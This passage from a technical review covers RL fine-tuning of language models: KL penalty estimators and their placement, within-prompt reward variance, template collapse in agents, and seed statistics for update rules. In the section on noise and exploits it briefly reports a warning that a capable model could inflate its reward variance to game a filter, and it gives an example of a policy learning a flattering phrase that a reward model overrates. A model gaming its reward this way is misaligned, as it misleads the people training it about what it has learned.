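| k1 | −0.549 | 0 | −0.549 |
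| k2 | −0.281 | −0.549 | −0.830 |
| k3 | −0.149 | −0.400 | −0.549 |

k2 has the wrong value but gives the right gradient when it is in the loss, as Liu and colleagues and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) both derive. k3 has the right value but gives the right gradient only when the code puts it in both places. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the advantages of the two with an estimator that takes its value from k3 and its gradient from k2.

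Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss matches k1 in the reward, but their proof treats a whole response as a single action. If the code instead squares each token's log-ratio and sums the results, the two no longer match exactly. An early token can lead the policy into text where it differs greatly from the reference model. With k1 in the reward, the penalty on that later text also counts against the early token, but a separate loss for each token doesn't include this effect.

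With k3 in the loss, the average gradient is that of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead of the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref). It still pulls the policy back towards the reference model, but with a different strength. If the policy makes a token 100 times as likely as the reference model does, the correct gradient multiplies ∇ log π by log 100 ≈ 4.6, while k3 multiplies it by only 0.99. If the policy makes a token 100 times less likely, the factors are −4.6 and −99. k3 in the loss therefore only weakly discourages tokens that the policy overuses, but produces very large gradients when the policy samples a token it has made far less likely than the reference model does.

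k3 in the reward can push the policy the wrong way. Suppose the policy in the example has drifted to giving A only 20 per cent of the time. k3 is then 2.00 for A and 1.20 for B, so the penalty is larger for the answer that the policy should be giving more often. Training on it makes A rarer still, and the push away from the reference model grows as the policy drifts. k1, by contrast, is −1.50 for A and 2.08 for B, so it rewards A and penalises B.

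### Four configurations in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, and a program checked the final answers. They computed advantages with RLOO, using five responses per prompt, and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Training was on-policy, so the current policy generated the responses for each update.

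| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable |

The two failures fit the gradients above. Using k3 in the reward can drive the policy away from the reference model, and using k1 in the loss adds noise without restraining the policy. k3 works in the loss despite its biased gradient, so a biased gradient does not always cause instability. The bias changes how strongly the penalty pulls the policy, but the pull is still towards the reference model.

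Noise only partly explains why training is unstable with k1 in the loss. Adding β · k1 to the loss is the same as subtracting β from every advantage. If four responses have RLOO advantages of 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3, a β of 1 changes them to 0, −4/3, −4/3 and −4/3, so the update makes three responses less probable and none more probable. The effect of subtracting β averages out over many batches but makes each update much noisier, so instability at β = 1 is unsurprising. However, Llama was also unstable at β = 0.05, which changes the advantages very little, and stable at 0.1. Chance differences between runs may be part of the reason. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and a figure caption give conflicting results for 0.1.

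Shah and colleagues then compared the final accuracy of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. They tested the models on two sets of maths problems, and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions to see how well the training carried over to other subjects. With β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was 6.21 per cent higher on maths and 19.06 per cent higher on science with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. Llama's was 15.94 per cent higher on maths and 3.65 per cent higher on science. These are relative gains, so 6.21 per cent would raise an accuracy of 60 per cent to about 63.7. The results are averages over three seeds, but they mention the seeds only for the final evaluations, so it is unclear whether they repeated the training.

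A further experiment suggests that a correct gradient matters more than the choice of estimator. The researchers trained Qwen for 150 steps with β = 0.1 and put k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct average gradient with either estimator. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone. The best results came from k1 in the reward on maths and from k3 in both positions on the science questions.

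The comparison still does not separate the direction of the gradient from its strength. At the same β, k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward restrain the policy by different amounts, and in these experiments less restraint generally gave better results. Accuracy fell as β rose in both maths and science. Among the runs that trained a smaller model to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, the one with no KL penalty did best. k3 in the loss may therefore have scored lower partly because it restrained the policy more. Consistent with this, the forward KL from the reference model stayed lower in the runs with k3 in the loss, although that is the quantity k3 in the loss minimises. A better test would compare the configurations at equal measured KL instead of equal β.

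### When the samples are out of date

Large training systems often generate responses and update the model at the same time to avoid leaving hardware idle. The responses then come from a policy that is several updates old, so none of the four configurations gives the correct gradient.

Shah and colleagues asynchronously trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given result. They set the KL coefficient β to only 0.005 and used asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which limit how far the policy generating the responses may lag behind the one being trained. Runs with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss were stable, while those with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no KL penalty were unstable. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, where k1 in the reward again led to higher accuracy than k3 in the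 loss on every test.

The penalty was useful here even though it had lowered accuracy in the on-policy runs. When an older version of the policy generated the responses, the update can push the current policy in directions that suited only the older one. Keeping the policy close to a fixed model limits how far these errors accumulate.

Stale samples also turn k1 in the loss from ineffective to harmful. The proof that its average gradient is zero requires the responses to come from the current policy. On older responses, minimising k1 lowers the probability of whatever the older policy wrote, good or bad, and so pushes the current policy away from the older one. This effect is zero on average at the moment of sampling and grows as the two policies separate. It may also contribute to instability in nominally on-policy runs, because the software that generates responses does not exactly match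 the software that trains on them.

### Studies that favour other choices

Liu and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, and describe k3 in the loss as a biased approximation. They trained maths models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO on fresh samples. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference model than k3 did, and the reward fluctuated less. Yet the average benchmark scores do not favour it:

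| | Maths, 7B | General, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | General, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No KL penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

k1 in the loss performed much like no penalty, as the theory predicts, although the 7-billion-parameter model suddenly drifted further from the reference model late in the run. k2 scored slightly below k3 in every column, and both scored far below training without a penalty. The researchers set β to 0.5, more than ten times the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*. At that strength the scores mostly show how much each penalty prevents the model from learning, and the penalty with the correct gradient prevented slightly more.

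These results do not contradict those of Shah and colleagues, because the experiments hardly overlap. Shah and colleagues did not test k2, and Liu and colleagues did not test k1 in the reward. Both found that k3 in the loss was workable on fresh samples. They disagree about whether the correct gradient improves accuracy, but one study's much larger β could explain this difference.

k3 failed outright in an experiment on a different kind of language model. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, trained diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They put each estimator in the loss and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. With k3, the KL estimate and the gradient had extreme spikes and the reward stayed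 low. With k1, the reward rose at first, then swung wildly and fell to zero. Only k2 gave steady improvement.

k3 contains r, the exponential of a log-ratio. GRPO normally computes r for each token, so the log-ratios are small. A diffusion model has no left-to-right token probabilities, so Ou and colleagues computed one r for the entire response. Suppose a response has 256 tokens and the reference model's log-probability is higher than the policy's by 0.05 nats per token. Summing k3 over the tokens gives about 0.33. Computing k3 once for the whole response means taking the exponential of 12.8, which is more than 360,000. k2 is half the squared log-ratio, so it gives 82 for the same response.

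The log-probabilities were rough estimates from two random maskings of each response, and the exponential magnifies their errors. The training also made eight updates per batch, so many samples were stale. This could explain why training with k1 collapsed here, while k1 had almost the same effect as no penalty in the on-policy runs of Liu and colleagues.

Ou and colleagues also replaced k3 with k2 in an older token-by-token method for diffusion models. Accuracy on Sudoku changed little, from 26.7 to 26.3 per cent with responses of 128 tokens, from 24.1 to 23.1 with 256, and from 15.9 to 18.8 with 512. Their own method reached 80 to 93 per cent. The spikes are therefore good evidence against applying k3 to whole responses, but little evidence about the per-token k3 in ordinary GRPO.

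### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

There are several reasons to drop the KL penalty when a program checks the answers. A checker is usually harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so the penalty is less necessary. A model that is learning to write long chains of reasoning may also have to move far from where it started, which the penalty discourages. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory used by the reference model, about 14 gigabytes for seven billion parameters at 16-bit precision. Shah and colleagues report that DAPO, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, leaves out the penalty to allow more exploration and save memory. Their own on-policy results and the scores in the table above support leaving it out when the goal is accuracy.

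These experiments also weaken the common argument that the penalty is worth keeping because it preserves abilities outside the training task. In Shah and colleagues' runs, stronger penalties lowered accuracy on the science questions, and Liu and colleagues' penalised models did much worse than their unpenalised ones on the general benchmarks. But these benchmarks cover a narrow range of abilities, and the experiments do not test whether a model trained without a penalty becomes worse at, say, conversation or following unusual instructions. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model also scored only 15.4 on the general benchmarks, so part of the gain from training may come from learning to present answers in the expected format.

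The best evidence for keeping the penalty comes from the runs with stale samples, where it prevented instability. Liu and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 method, as evidence that KL regularisation still prevents overfitting and keeps very long training runs stable. ProRL keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. It uses k2 in the loss, the form Liu and colleagues advocate.

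Resetting the reference model addresses a specific problem with a fixed one. As the policy moves away, the penalty grows until it cancels any further gain in reward, and learning stalls. A reset returns the penalty to zero and lets learning continue. The formula for the ideal policy shows how much this loosens the restraint. If training reaches its optimum before each reset, the first two rounds give

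π_1 ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(r/β) = π_ref · exp(2r/β)

where r is now the reward. Two rounds with a penalty of β end at the same policy as one round with β/2, and ten rounds at the same policy as one with β/10. Real runs rarely reach the optimum, but the direction is the same. Resets keep each stage of training close to its starting point while the total distance from the original model keeps growing. They therefore offer some stability but little protection against a flawed reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* makes the change gradual by using a moving average of the policy as the reference.

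### What a KL curve needs beside it

A KL curve is hard to interpret unless the paper names the estimator. In the two-answer example, the same policy has a KL of 0.511 under k1 and 0.734 under k2. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) reports that Kimi k1.5 uses k2 and *DeepSeekMath* uses k3. It also describes StableReinforce, which penalises forward KL from the policy that generated the samples, not from the reference model. A paper should therefore state which two models its curve compares and in which direction. If the reference model changes during training, the paper should also report KL from the original reference model.

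The placement of the penalty matters as much as β. A run reported as using a "KL penalty with β = 0.1" could have the correct gradient (k1 in the reward), no effective penalty (k1 in the loss) or a penalty that can push the policy the wrong way (k3 in the reward). Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in three popular training libraries (veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL), so the correct version does not require new code.

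A paper that reports KL with k3 should say whether it computed r for each token or for the whole response, as well as whether the reported figure is per token or per response. Applying the formula to a whole response gives a different result from summing its values over the tokens, as the Sudoku experiment showed.

Finally, the paper should state which policy generated the samples and how out of date it was. PyTorch's documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 is an unbiased estimate of KL only on tokens sampled from the distribution whose probabilities the code uses. On other tokens k3 is still never negative, so the curve does not show the problem. Sampling at a different temperature or excluding unlikely tokens can cause the same mismatch if the code ignores those settings when it calculates the probabilities. A k1 curve can show that something is wrong.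 In the diffusion experiment of Ou and colleagues, the k1 estimate fell far below zero during the collapse, which a true KL divergence cannot do.

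## Reward variance among responses to one prompt

Under RLOO and GRPO, the policy learns from the reward only when responses to the same prompt score differently, whereas a KL penalty acts on the policy whatever the scores. Within-prompt reward variance measures how large these differences are. A fall in this variance can mean either that the policy has mastered its tasks or that training has gone wrong.

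### What a group of eight responses can teach

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem, and a checker gives 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one. If seven are right, the group's mean is 0.875 and its standard deviation is 0.331. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of 0.125/0.331 ≈ +0.38 and the wrong one −0.875/0.331 ≈ −2.65, so the wrong answer's advantage is as large in magnitude as those of the seven right answers combined. With four right and four wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1, and with all eight right, they are zero.

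Dividing by the standard deviation might seem to make every mixed group equally influential. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that it does not. If k of the G answers are right, averaging the advantage times ∇ log π over the group gives

update = σ · (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G

Here s₊ and s₋ are the averages of ∇ log π over the right and wrong answers, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for seven against one and zero for a unanimous group. RLOO does not divide by σ, so its update is proportional to σ² and lopsided groups contribute even less. The size of the update also depends on the length of s₊ − s₋, which can differ between prompts, although Bay and Yearick call σ the exact size.

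If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G answers score the same is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

At a success rate of 90 per cent, 43 per cent of groups of eight responses have no reward variance and so provide no learning signal from the reward. This share is under 1 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent and 92 per cent at a success rate of 99 per cent. Larger groups reduce it. At a success rate of 90 per cent, it falls to 19 per cent with groups of 16.

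Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 59 per cent of groups of four would have no reward variance, compared with 44 per cent of groups of eight, 32 per cent of groups of 16 and 17 per cent of groups of 64. The model had got all 64 attempts right or all 64 wrong on 11.2 per cent of the problems, and they treat these problems as producing no variance at any group size. That goes too far, because a model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem will fail 64 times in a row more than half the time.

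Zero-variance groups can still change the policy if the loss contains a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports GRPO training on 190 maths problems on which a 1.5-billion-parameter model got either all or none of 512 attempts right. The KL penalty dominated the updates. In PPO, the baseline comes from a value network, so the advantages can be nonzero even when all the responses score the same, if the network's prediction is wrong.

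### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, but the differences can be very small. Razin and colleagues prove that small differences slow training down. Their theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1 and a policy that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Let V be the within-prompt variance of the proxy reward under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time until the average reward on any prompt has risen by a given amount is then at least

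t ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

where C depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. The bound covers gold reward as well as proxy reward. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, the minimum time grows as V^(−1/2), so the same reduction raises it about 32-fold.

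The proof starts from the gradient of the average reward, which is the average of (r − mean reward) · ∇ log π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the typical length of ∇ log π, so low variance means a small gradient. Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. The weights therefore hardly move for a long time, and the response probabilities stay nearly the same, as does the average of any bounded score, including the gold reward.

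The bound does not include the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Suppose three equally likely responses have gold rewards of 1, 0 and −1. A reward model that scores them 0.001, 0 and −0.001 ranks every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores is a million times smaller than that of the gold rewards. Best-of-n would choose the same response using either the scores or the gold rewards, but the exact gradient is 1,000 times smaller with the scores. Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise gold reward quickly, provided it scores one good response much higher than the rest.

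The theorem matters less for training methods that rescale rewards, such as GRPO. The widely used Adam optimiser also keeps its step size roughly constant when all gradients shrink by the same factor. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the rewards by a constant did not change their results, and they point out that doing so amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate along with the signal. Low variance is probably most harmful when the differences between scores are small relative to the noise, or when some prompts have much less variance than others.

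### Testing variance against accuracy

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and the responses in UltraFeedback, all labelled by ArmoRM. They also made a sixth by multiplying the gold reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which leaves every ranking unchanged. They then standardised each model's scores over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. Some of the resulting values were:

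| Source of reward | Within-prompt variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, compressed on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

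The standardised scores have a total variance of 1, so these variances are also approximate shares of the total. About 63 per cent of the variation in the first proxy's scores is between responses to the same prompt, compared with 26 per cent for the gold reward. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which RLOO's baseline removes.

Across the six reward models, within-prompt variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward after one epoch (half a pass through the prompts) and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain in gold reward (−0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback), partly because the six include a perfectly accurate model built to have low variance. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in gold reward best, with a correlation of 0.94. Early in training, optimising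 one of the proxies raised gold reward faster than optimising the gold reward itself. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies than under the gold reward, and sometimes fell.

Reward variance was less strongly correlated with the gain in gold reward when the researchers repeated the experiment with a one-billion-parameter model. They ran four versions, which varied the supervised training data, the gold reward model or the way of standardising scores. Variance had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.94 with the gain in proxy reward, but only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gain in gold reward. Six reward models are also few for estimating a correlation. The compressed gold reward is a weak test of the theory, since RLOO gets almost no reward signal from half of the prompts and should therefore learn more slowly. GRPO would largely undo the compression.

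Accuracy had another benefit. To reach a given gold reward, policies trained with accurate reward models generally needed less KL from the reference.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, and no reward model gives high variance for every policy. Suppose A and B are equally good answers to a prompt. One reward model gives 1 to A and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for B. For a policy that produces A 30 per cent of the time and B once in 10,000 responses, the variance is 0.84 under the first model and 0.0004 under the second. The policy will learn quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. If the probabilities of A and B were swapped, the policy would learn faster from the second. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simplified policy with one parameter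 per response.

They then trained several policies with four publicly available reward models and compared the gains in gold reward, averaged over three runs. The best reward model for one policy could be the worst for another. For example, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain of the four (0.320) for a one-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, but the smallest (0.097) for the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model.

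Reward variance alone was not enough to identify the best reward model. When a one-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained with RLOO, GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four reward models but gave the largest gain in gold reward, 0.176. It also gave the largest gain with GRPO. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in proxy reward for all six policies. But it was the least accurate of the four on the policies' own responses, and it gave the Pythia model the smallest gain in gold reward, 0.108.

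### Agents whose reasoning stops depending on the prompt

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied reward variance in agents that reason and act over several turns. The tasks included maths problems, the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid without falling into a hole). Most runs trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for up to 400 updates, with 16 attempts at each of eight prompts per update.

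Reward variance shrank during training as more and more prompts gave nearly the same reward on every attempt. In Sokoban, the overall variance within prompts collapsed late in training. The code ended a run if the variance stayed below 10 per cent of its initial level for five updates in a row.

They also found a failure that they call template collapse, in which the agent's reasoning still varies from one attempt to the next but no longer depends on the prompt. They describe it with an identity from information theory. If X is the prompt and Z the reasoning,

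H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning. H(Z|X) is the entropy of the reasoning for a given prompt, which training logs usually record. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt. An agent that picks one of four stock phrases at random, whatever the puzzle, has H(Z|X) = log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats and zero mutual information. An agent with four equally likely lines of reasoning specific to each puzzle has the same H(Z|X) but positive mutual information, so a curve of H(Z|X) does not distinguish the two agents.

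To estimate mutual information, Wang and colleagues calculated how probable each piece of reasoning was under every prompt in the batch. One measure is how often the reasoning was most probable under the prompt that produced it. With eight prompts, chance would give 12.5 per cent. In unfiltered runs, the measure declined well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high.

Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filters, one measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information therefore tracked success more closely than entropy did, though still only modestly. Some of its correlation with success may come from the filtering, which raised both.

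Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to low reward variance. The reward's contribution to the gradient shrinks as the variance falls, while the KL penalty and entropy bonus act equally strongly on every prompt. When they sorted prompts into six groups by variance, the gradient from the reward was larger in each higher-variance group, and the gradient from the penalty and bonus stayed about the same. If most prompts have low variance, the penalty and bonus largely determine the update.

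This explanation is more convincing for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty. The bonus rewards variety whether or not it depends on the prompt. The penalty pulls the policy towards a reference model whose reasoning presumably depends on the prompt, so it should help preserve that dependence. One of the paper's own appendices gives an argument that a policy close to the reference in KL is also close to it in mutual information.

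### Training on high-variance prompts

The simplest filter discards groups with no variance. DAPO does this and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Wang and colleagues rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the top ones that together account for, say, 90 per cent of the batch's total variance. They don't sample replacements, so the updates take less time. On Sokoban, filtering shortened each training step by 26 to 41 per cent.

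With PPO, filtering raised the peak success rate from 12.9 to 28.9 per cent on Sokoban and from 67.0 to 77.9 per cent on FrozenLake. Maths and Countdown were already above 90 per cent and hardly changed. With GRPO, filtering raised the rate by 9.0 points on Sokoban but lowered it by 3.0 on FrozenLake. The paper reports an average gain of 3.7 points for GRPO over the four tasks, but its figures for the individual tasks average only 2.4.

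The size of the benefit is uncertain. Different tables in the paper show gains of about 8, 11, 16 and 20 points for the same model on Sokoban with the same 90 per cent setting. Some of this variation may come from differences between random seeds. Using each run's peak also tends to overstate the performance of runs with large fluctuations.

In a more direct experiment, the researchers divided the Sokoban prompts in each batch into four groups by reward variance and trained a separate policy on each group. The policies trained on the two higher-variance groups had success rates of 21.1 and 19.5 per cent, compared with 10.7 and 11.0 per cent for the two lower-variance groups. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers chose the training prompts by variance, but it does not separate the effect of variance from that of difficulty. Solving a puzzle earns 10 points, far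 more than anything else in the game, so high-variance prompts are mostly puzzles that the agent solves only some of the time.

Wang and colleagues widened the spread of rewards by keeping every prompt but only its highest- and lowest-scoring attempts. This raised success on Sokoban from 12.9 to 16.8 per cent, less than the 23.6 per cent they reached by filtering prompts. Their measure of mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20, so success can rise while mutual information falls.

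### What a fall in variance can mean

With a pass-or-fail reward, low variance on a prompt means that the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) tracks the share of prompts with nonzero variance, which does not distinguish between these two cases. Counting prompts whose responses all pass separately from those whose responses all fail would show which it is.

Three causes of falling variance call for different responses:

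| Cause | Proxy reward | Responses | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy has mastered the tasks | Near its maximum | Still varied and specific to the prompt | High |
| The policy has collapsed | Often low, but can be high | Nearly identical, or the same templates for every prompt | Usually low or falling |
| The reward has saturated | Near its maximum | Still varied | Well below its maximum, with differences between responses |

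Entropy, or a count of distinct responses, can show whether a policy keeps repeating one answer. Detecting template collapse requires measuring how much the responses depend on the prompt, for example with mutual information.

Mastery and saturation can look identical in a log that contains only proxy reward, variance and entropy. Telling them apart requires gold scores for several responses to the same prompt. For example, if a checker runs only two easy tests on each program, every program may pass and the variance will be zero. A larger set of hidden tests may show that half of the programs are faulty. The policy could still improve, but not from this checker's rewards, which are the same for correct and faulty programs.

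Wang and colleagues' stopping rule would end both runs that had collapsed and runs that had mastered their tasks. Ending a run does little harm if nothing remains to be learned, but the rule should not be used to count failed runs.

### High variance from noise or exploits

A reward can have high variance and teach nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each response gets 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25, the maximum for a pass-or-fail reward. GRPO will then make large updates in random directions. More generally, the variance on a prompt is the sum of two parts:

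Var(r) = variance of the responses' expected scores + average variance of the score for a fixed response

Reward variance among responses to one prompt comes partly from differences between the responses and partly from noise in the scorer. The model can learn only from the differences. When the scorer is random, as with a language model used as a judge, scoring the same responses twice gives an estimate of the noise.

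Wang and colleagues tested the effect of noise by making more of the agent's moves in FrozenLake random. Filtering prompts by reward variance helped when up to half of the moves were random. At 80 to 100 per cent the advantage disappeared, because luck produced much of the variance. Filtering also did not help when all prompts had similar variance. In a GRPO run on FrozenLake where the standard deviation of the variances was a third of their mean, filtering lowered success by 5 points. In two Sokoban runs where the standard deviation was larger than the mean, filtering raised success by 3 to 5 points.

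Errors in a reward model can also create variance. Suppose one response in ten contains a flattering phrase that the reward model overrates by 5 points, and that these responses are otherwise as good as the rest. This adds 0.1 · 0.9 · 5² = 2.25 to the variance. A filter would be more likely to keep the prompts on which the phrase appears, and the policy would learn to use it sooner. The tasks in *RAGEN-2* had programmed rewards, so the results do not show how filtering works with a flawed reward model. Wang and colleagues warn, however, that a capable model could inflate its reward variance to game the filter.

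The covariance formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows what variance leaves out. Under a strong KL penalty of weight λ, the best possible gain in proxy reward is about Var(proxy)/λ, but the same approximation for gold reward gives

gold gain ≈ Cov(proxy, gold)/λ

with the covariance measured among the reference model's responses to the same prompt. Gold reward therefore rises only if the responses that the proxy prefers are also better. This fits the results for RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance and the largest proxy gains, but poor gold gains. Estimating the covariance requires gold scores for only a sample of responses from the starting model, so researchers can compare reward models in this way before any training.

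## Comparing update rules by reward curves and repeated runs

Papers that propose a new update rule usually support it with a reward curve that ends higher or fluctuates less than that of PPO or GRPO. In 2024, for example, Ahmadian and colleagues argued for replacing PPO in RLHF with simpler methods based on REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, and many other variants have followed. But rerunning the same method with a different random seed also changes the curve, sometimes by as much as switching methods does.

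### A squared error in place of clipping

In PPO, the push on a token stops abruptly at the clipping limit. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, replace this with a push that fades gradually. For each token they compute the log-ratio

ℓ = log π(token) − log π_old(token)

where π_old is the version of the policy that produced the rollout, and minimise

[max(0, α − s · ℓ)]²

Here s is +1 for a positive advantage and −1 for a negative one, and α is 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the size of the gradient starts at 0.4 when ℓ is 0, halves by ℓ = 0.1 and reaches zero at ℓ = 0.2, when the token has become 22 per cent more probable. The researchers call the rule Output Reset (OR), after a technique for training classifiers.

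OR differs from PPO in more than smoothness. PPO's gradient is 300 times larger for an advantage of 3 than for one of 0.01, while OR uses only the sign of the advantage, so its gradient is the same size for both. The gradients also differ for tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way. If a token with an advantage of −1 has become 148 times more probable (ℓ = 5), its gradient has size 148 in PPO and 10.4 in OR. If a token with an advantage of +1 has become 148 times less probable, its gradient has size 0.007 in PPO and 10.4 in OR. Any of these differences could explain a difference in results.

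The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using one consumer graphics card and the same reward model for all runs. They tested PPO and GRPO, each with and without OR, and ran each of these four methods with three seeds. Each run had 500 steps, with four prompts per step and four passes over each batch. Limited memory restricted GRPO to two responses per group.

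| | Final reward (mean) | Across-seed standard deviation | Drift per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with clipping | 0.195 | 0.110 | 0.3–0.5 |
| PPO with OR | 0.500 | 0.158 | 0.3–0.5 |
| GRPO with clipping | 0.488 | 0.080 | 5–13 |
| GRPO with OR | 0.457 | 0.027 | about the same as GRPO |

Drift is the average size of ℓ over the sampled tokens late in training. The PPO and GRPO rows are not a fair comparison because the methods also differed in response length and in how they applied the KL penalty.

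OR raised PPO's reward by 0.305. On the reward model's scale, this means people should prefer the response from PPO with OR to the one from PPO alone about 58 per cent of the time. However, the reward model agreed with people's choices on only 60 to 61 per cent of pairs, even in its own training data.

### What three seeds can show

Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming that both methods have the same spread. It divides the difference by its standard error, which for the PPO pair gives

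t = (0.500 − 0.195) / √((0.158² + 0.110²)/3) ≈ 2.7

With three runs per method, the test has only about 3.6 degrees of freedom. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 6 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.63, so the improvement could be large or nonexistent.

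For the GRPO pair, t is only about 0.6, and chance would produce a gap that large more than half the time. The change in spread between seeds is more striking. OR cut the standard deviation from 0.080 to 0.027, a variance ratio of about 8.8. If the true variances were equal, three runs per method would give a ratio of at least F with probability 1/(1 + F), which is about one in ten here. Counting equally large ratios in the other direction makes it one in five, which is the fairer figure because OR increased the spread in the PPO pair. The data are compatible with GRPO's true standard deviation being anywhere from half to 18 times that of GRPO with OR.

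Rane and colleagues warn that three seeds do not support significance tests or a general claim of lower variance. With six seeds per method, the same variance ratio would have been significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. Running three more seeds of each GRPO method would have taken about six hours, based on their reported run times.

Both tests assume the runs are independent and final rewards follow a normal distribution. The variance test is particularly sensitive to departures from normality, which occur when a method occasionally collapses. The calculation also assumes the standard deviations use n − 1 as the divisor. If they use n, the default in some software, t for the PPO pair drops to 2.2 and the 6 per cent becomes about 10 per cent.

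A more basic problem is that each final reward comes from the last training step, which used only four prompts. If individual response scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of four independent responses has a standard deviation of 0.1, almost the entire spread of the clipped PPO runs. Much of the "across-seed" spread may therefore reflect which prompts came up last. Scoring each final policy on several hundred fixed prompts would remove most of this noise without more training.

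### Drift figures that do not fit together

A drift of 0.4 means that a token's probability changed by a factor of about 1.5. A drift of 5 means a factor of 148, and a drift of 13 means a factor of more than 400,000, all within four passes over one batch. The GRPO runs still ended with high rewards, although their loss had peaks in the hundreds. The clipped PPO runs had a smooth loss and little drift but the lowest reward. Rane and colleagues conclude that reward, the behaviour of the loss and policy drift are separate aspects of stability.

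The placement of the KL penalty may explain part of the difference in drift. The PPO runs used k1, the plain log-ratio to the reference model, in the reward, while the GRPO runs used it in the loss. Using k1 in the loss made training unstable in several of Shah and colleagues' runs.

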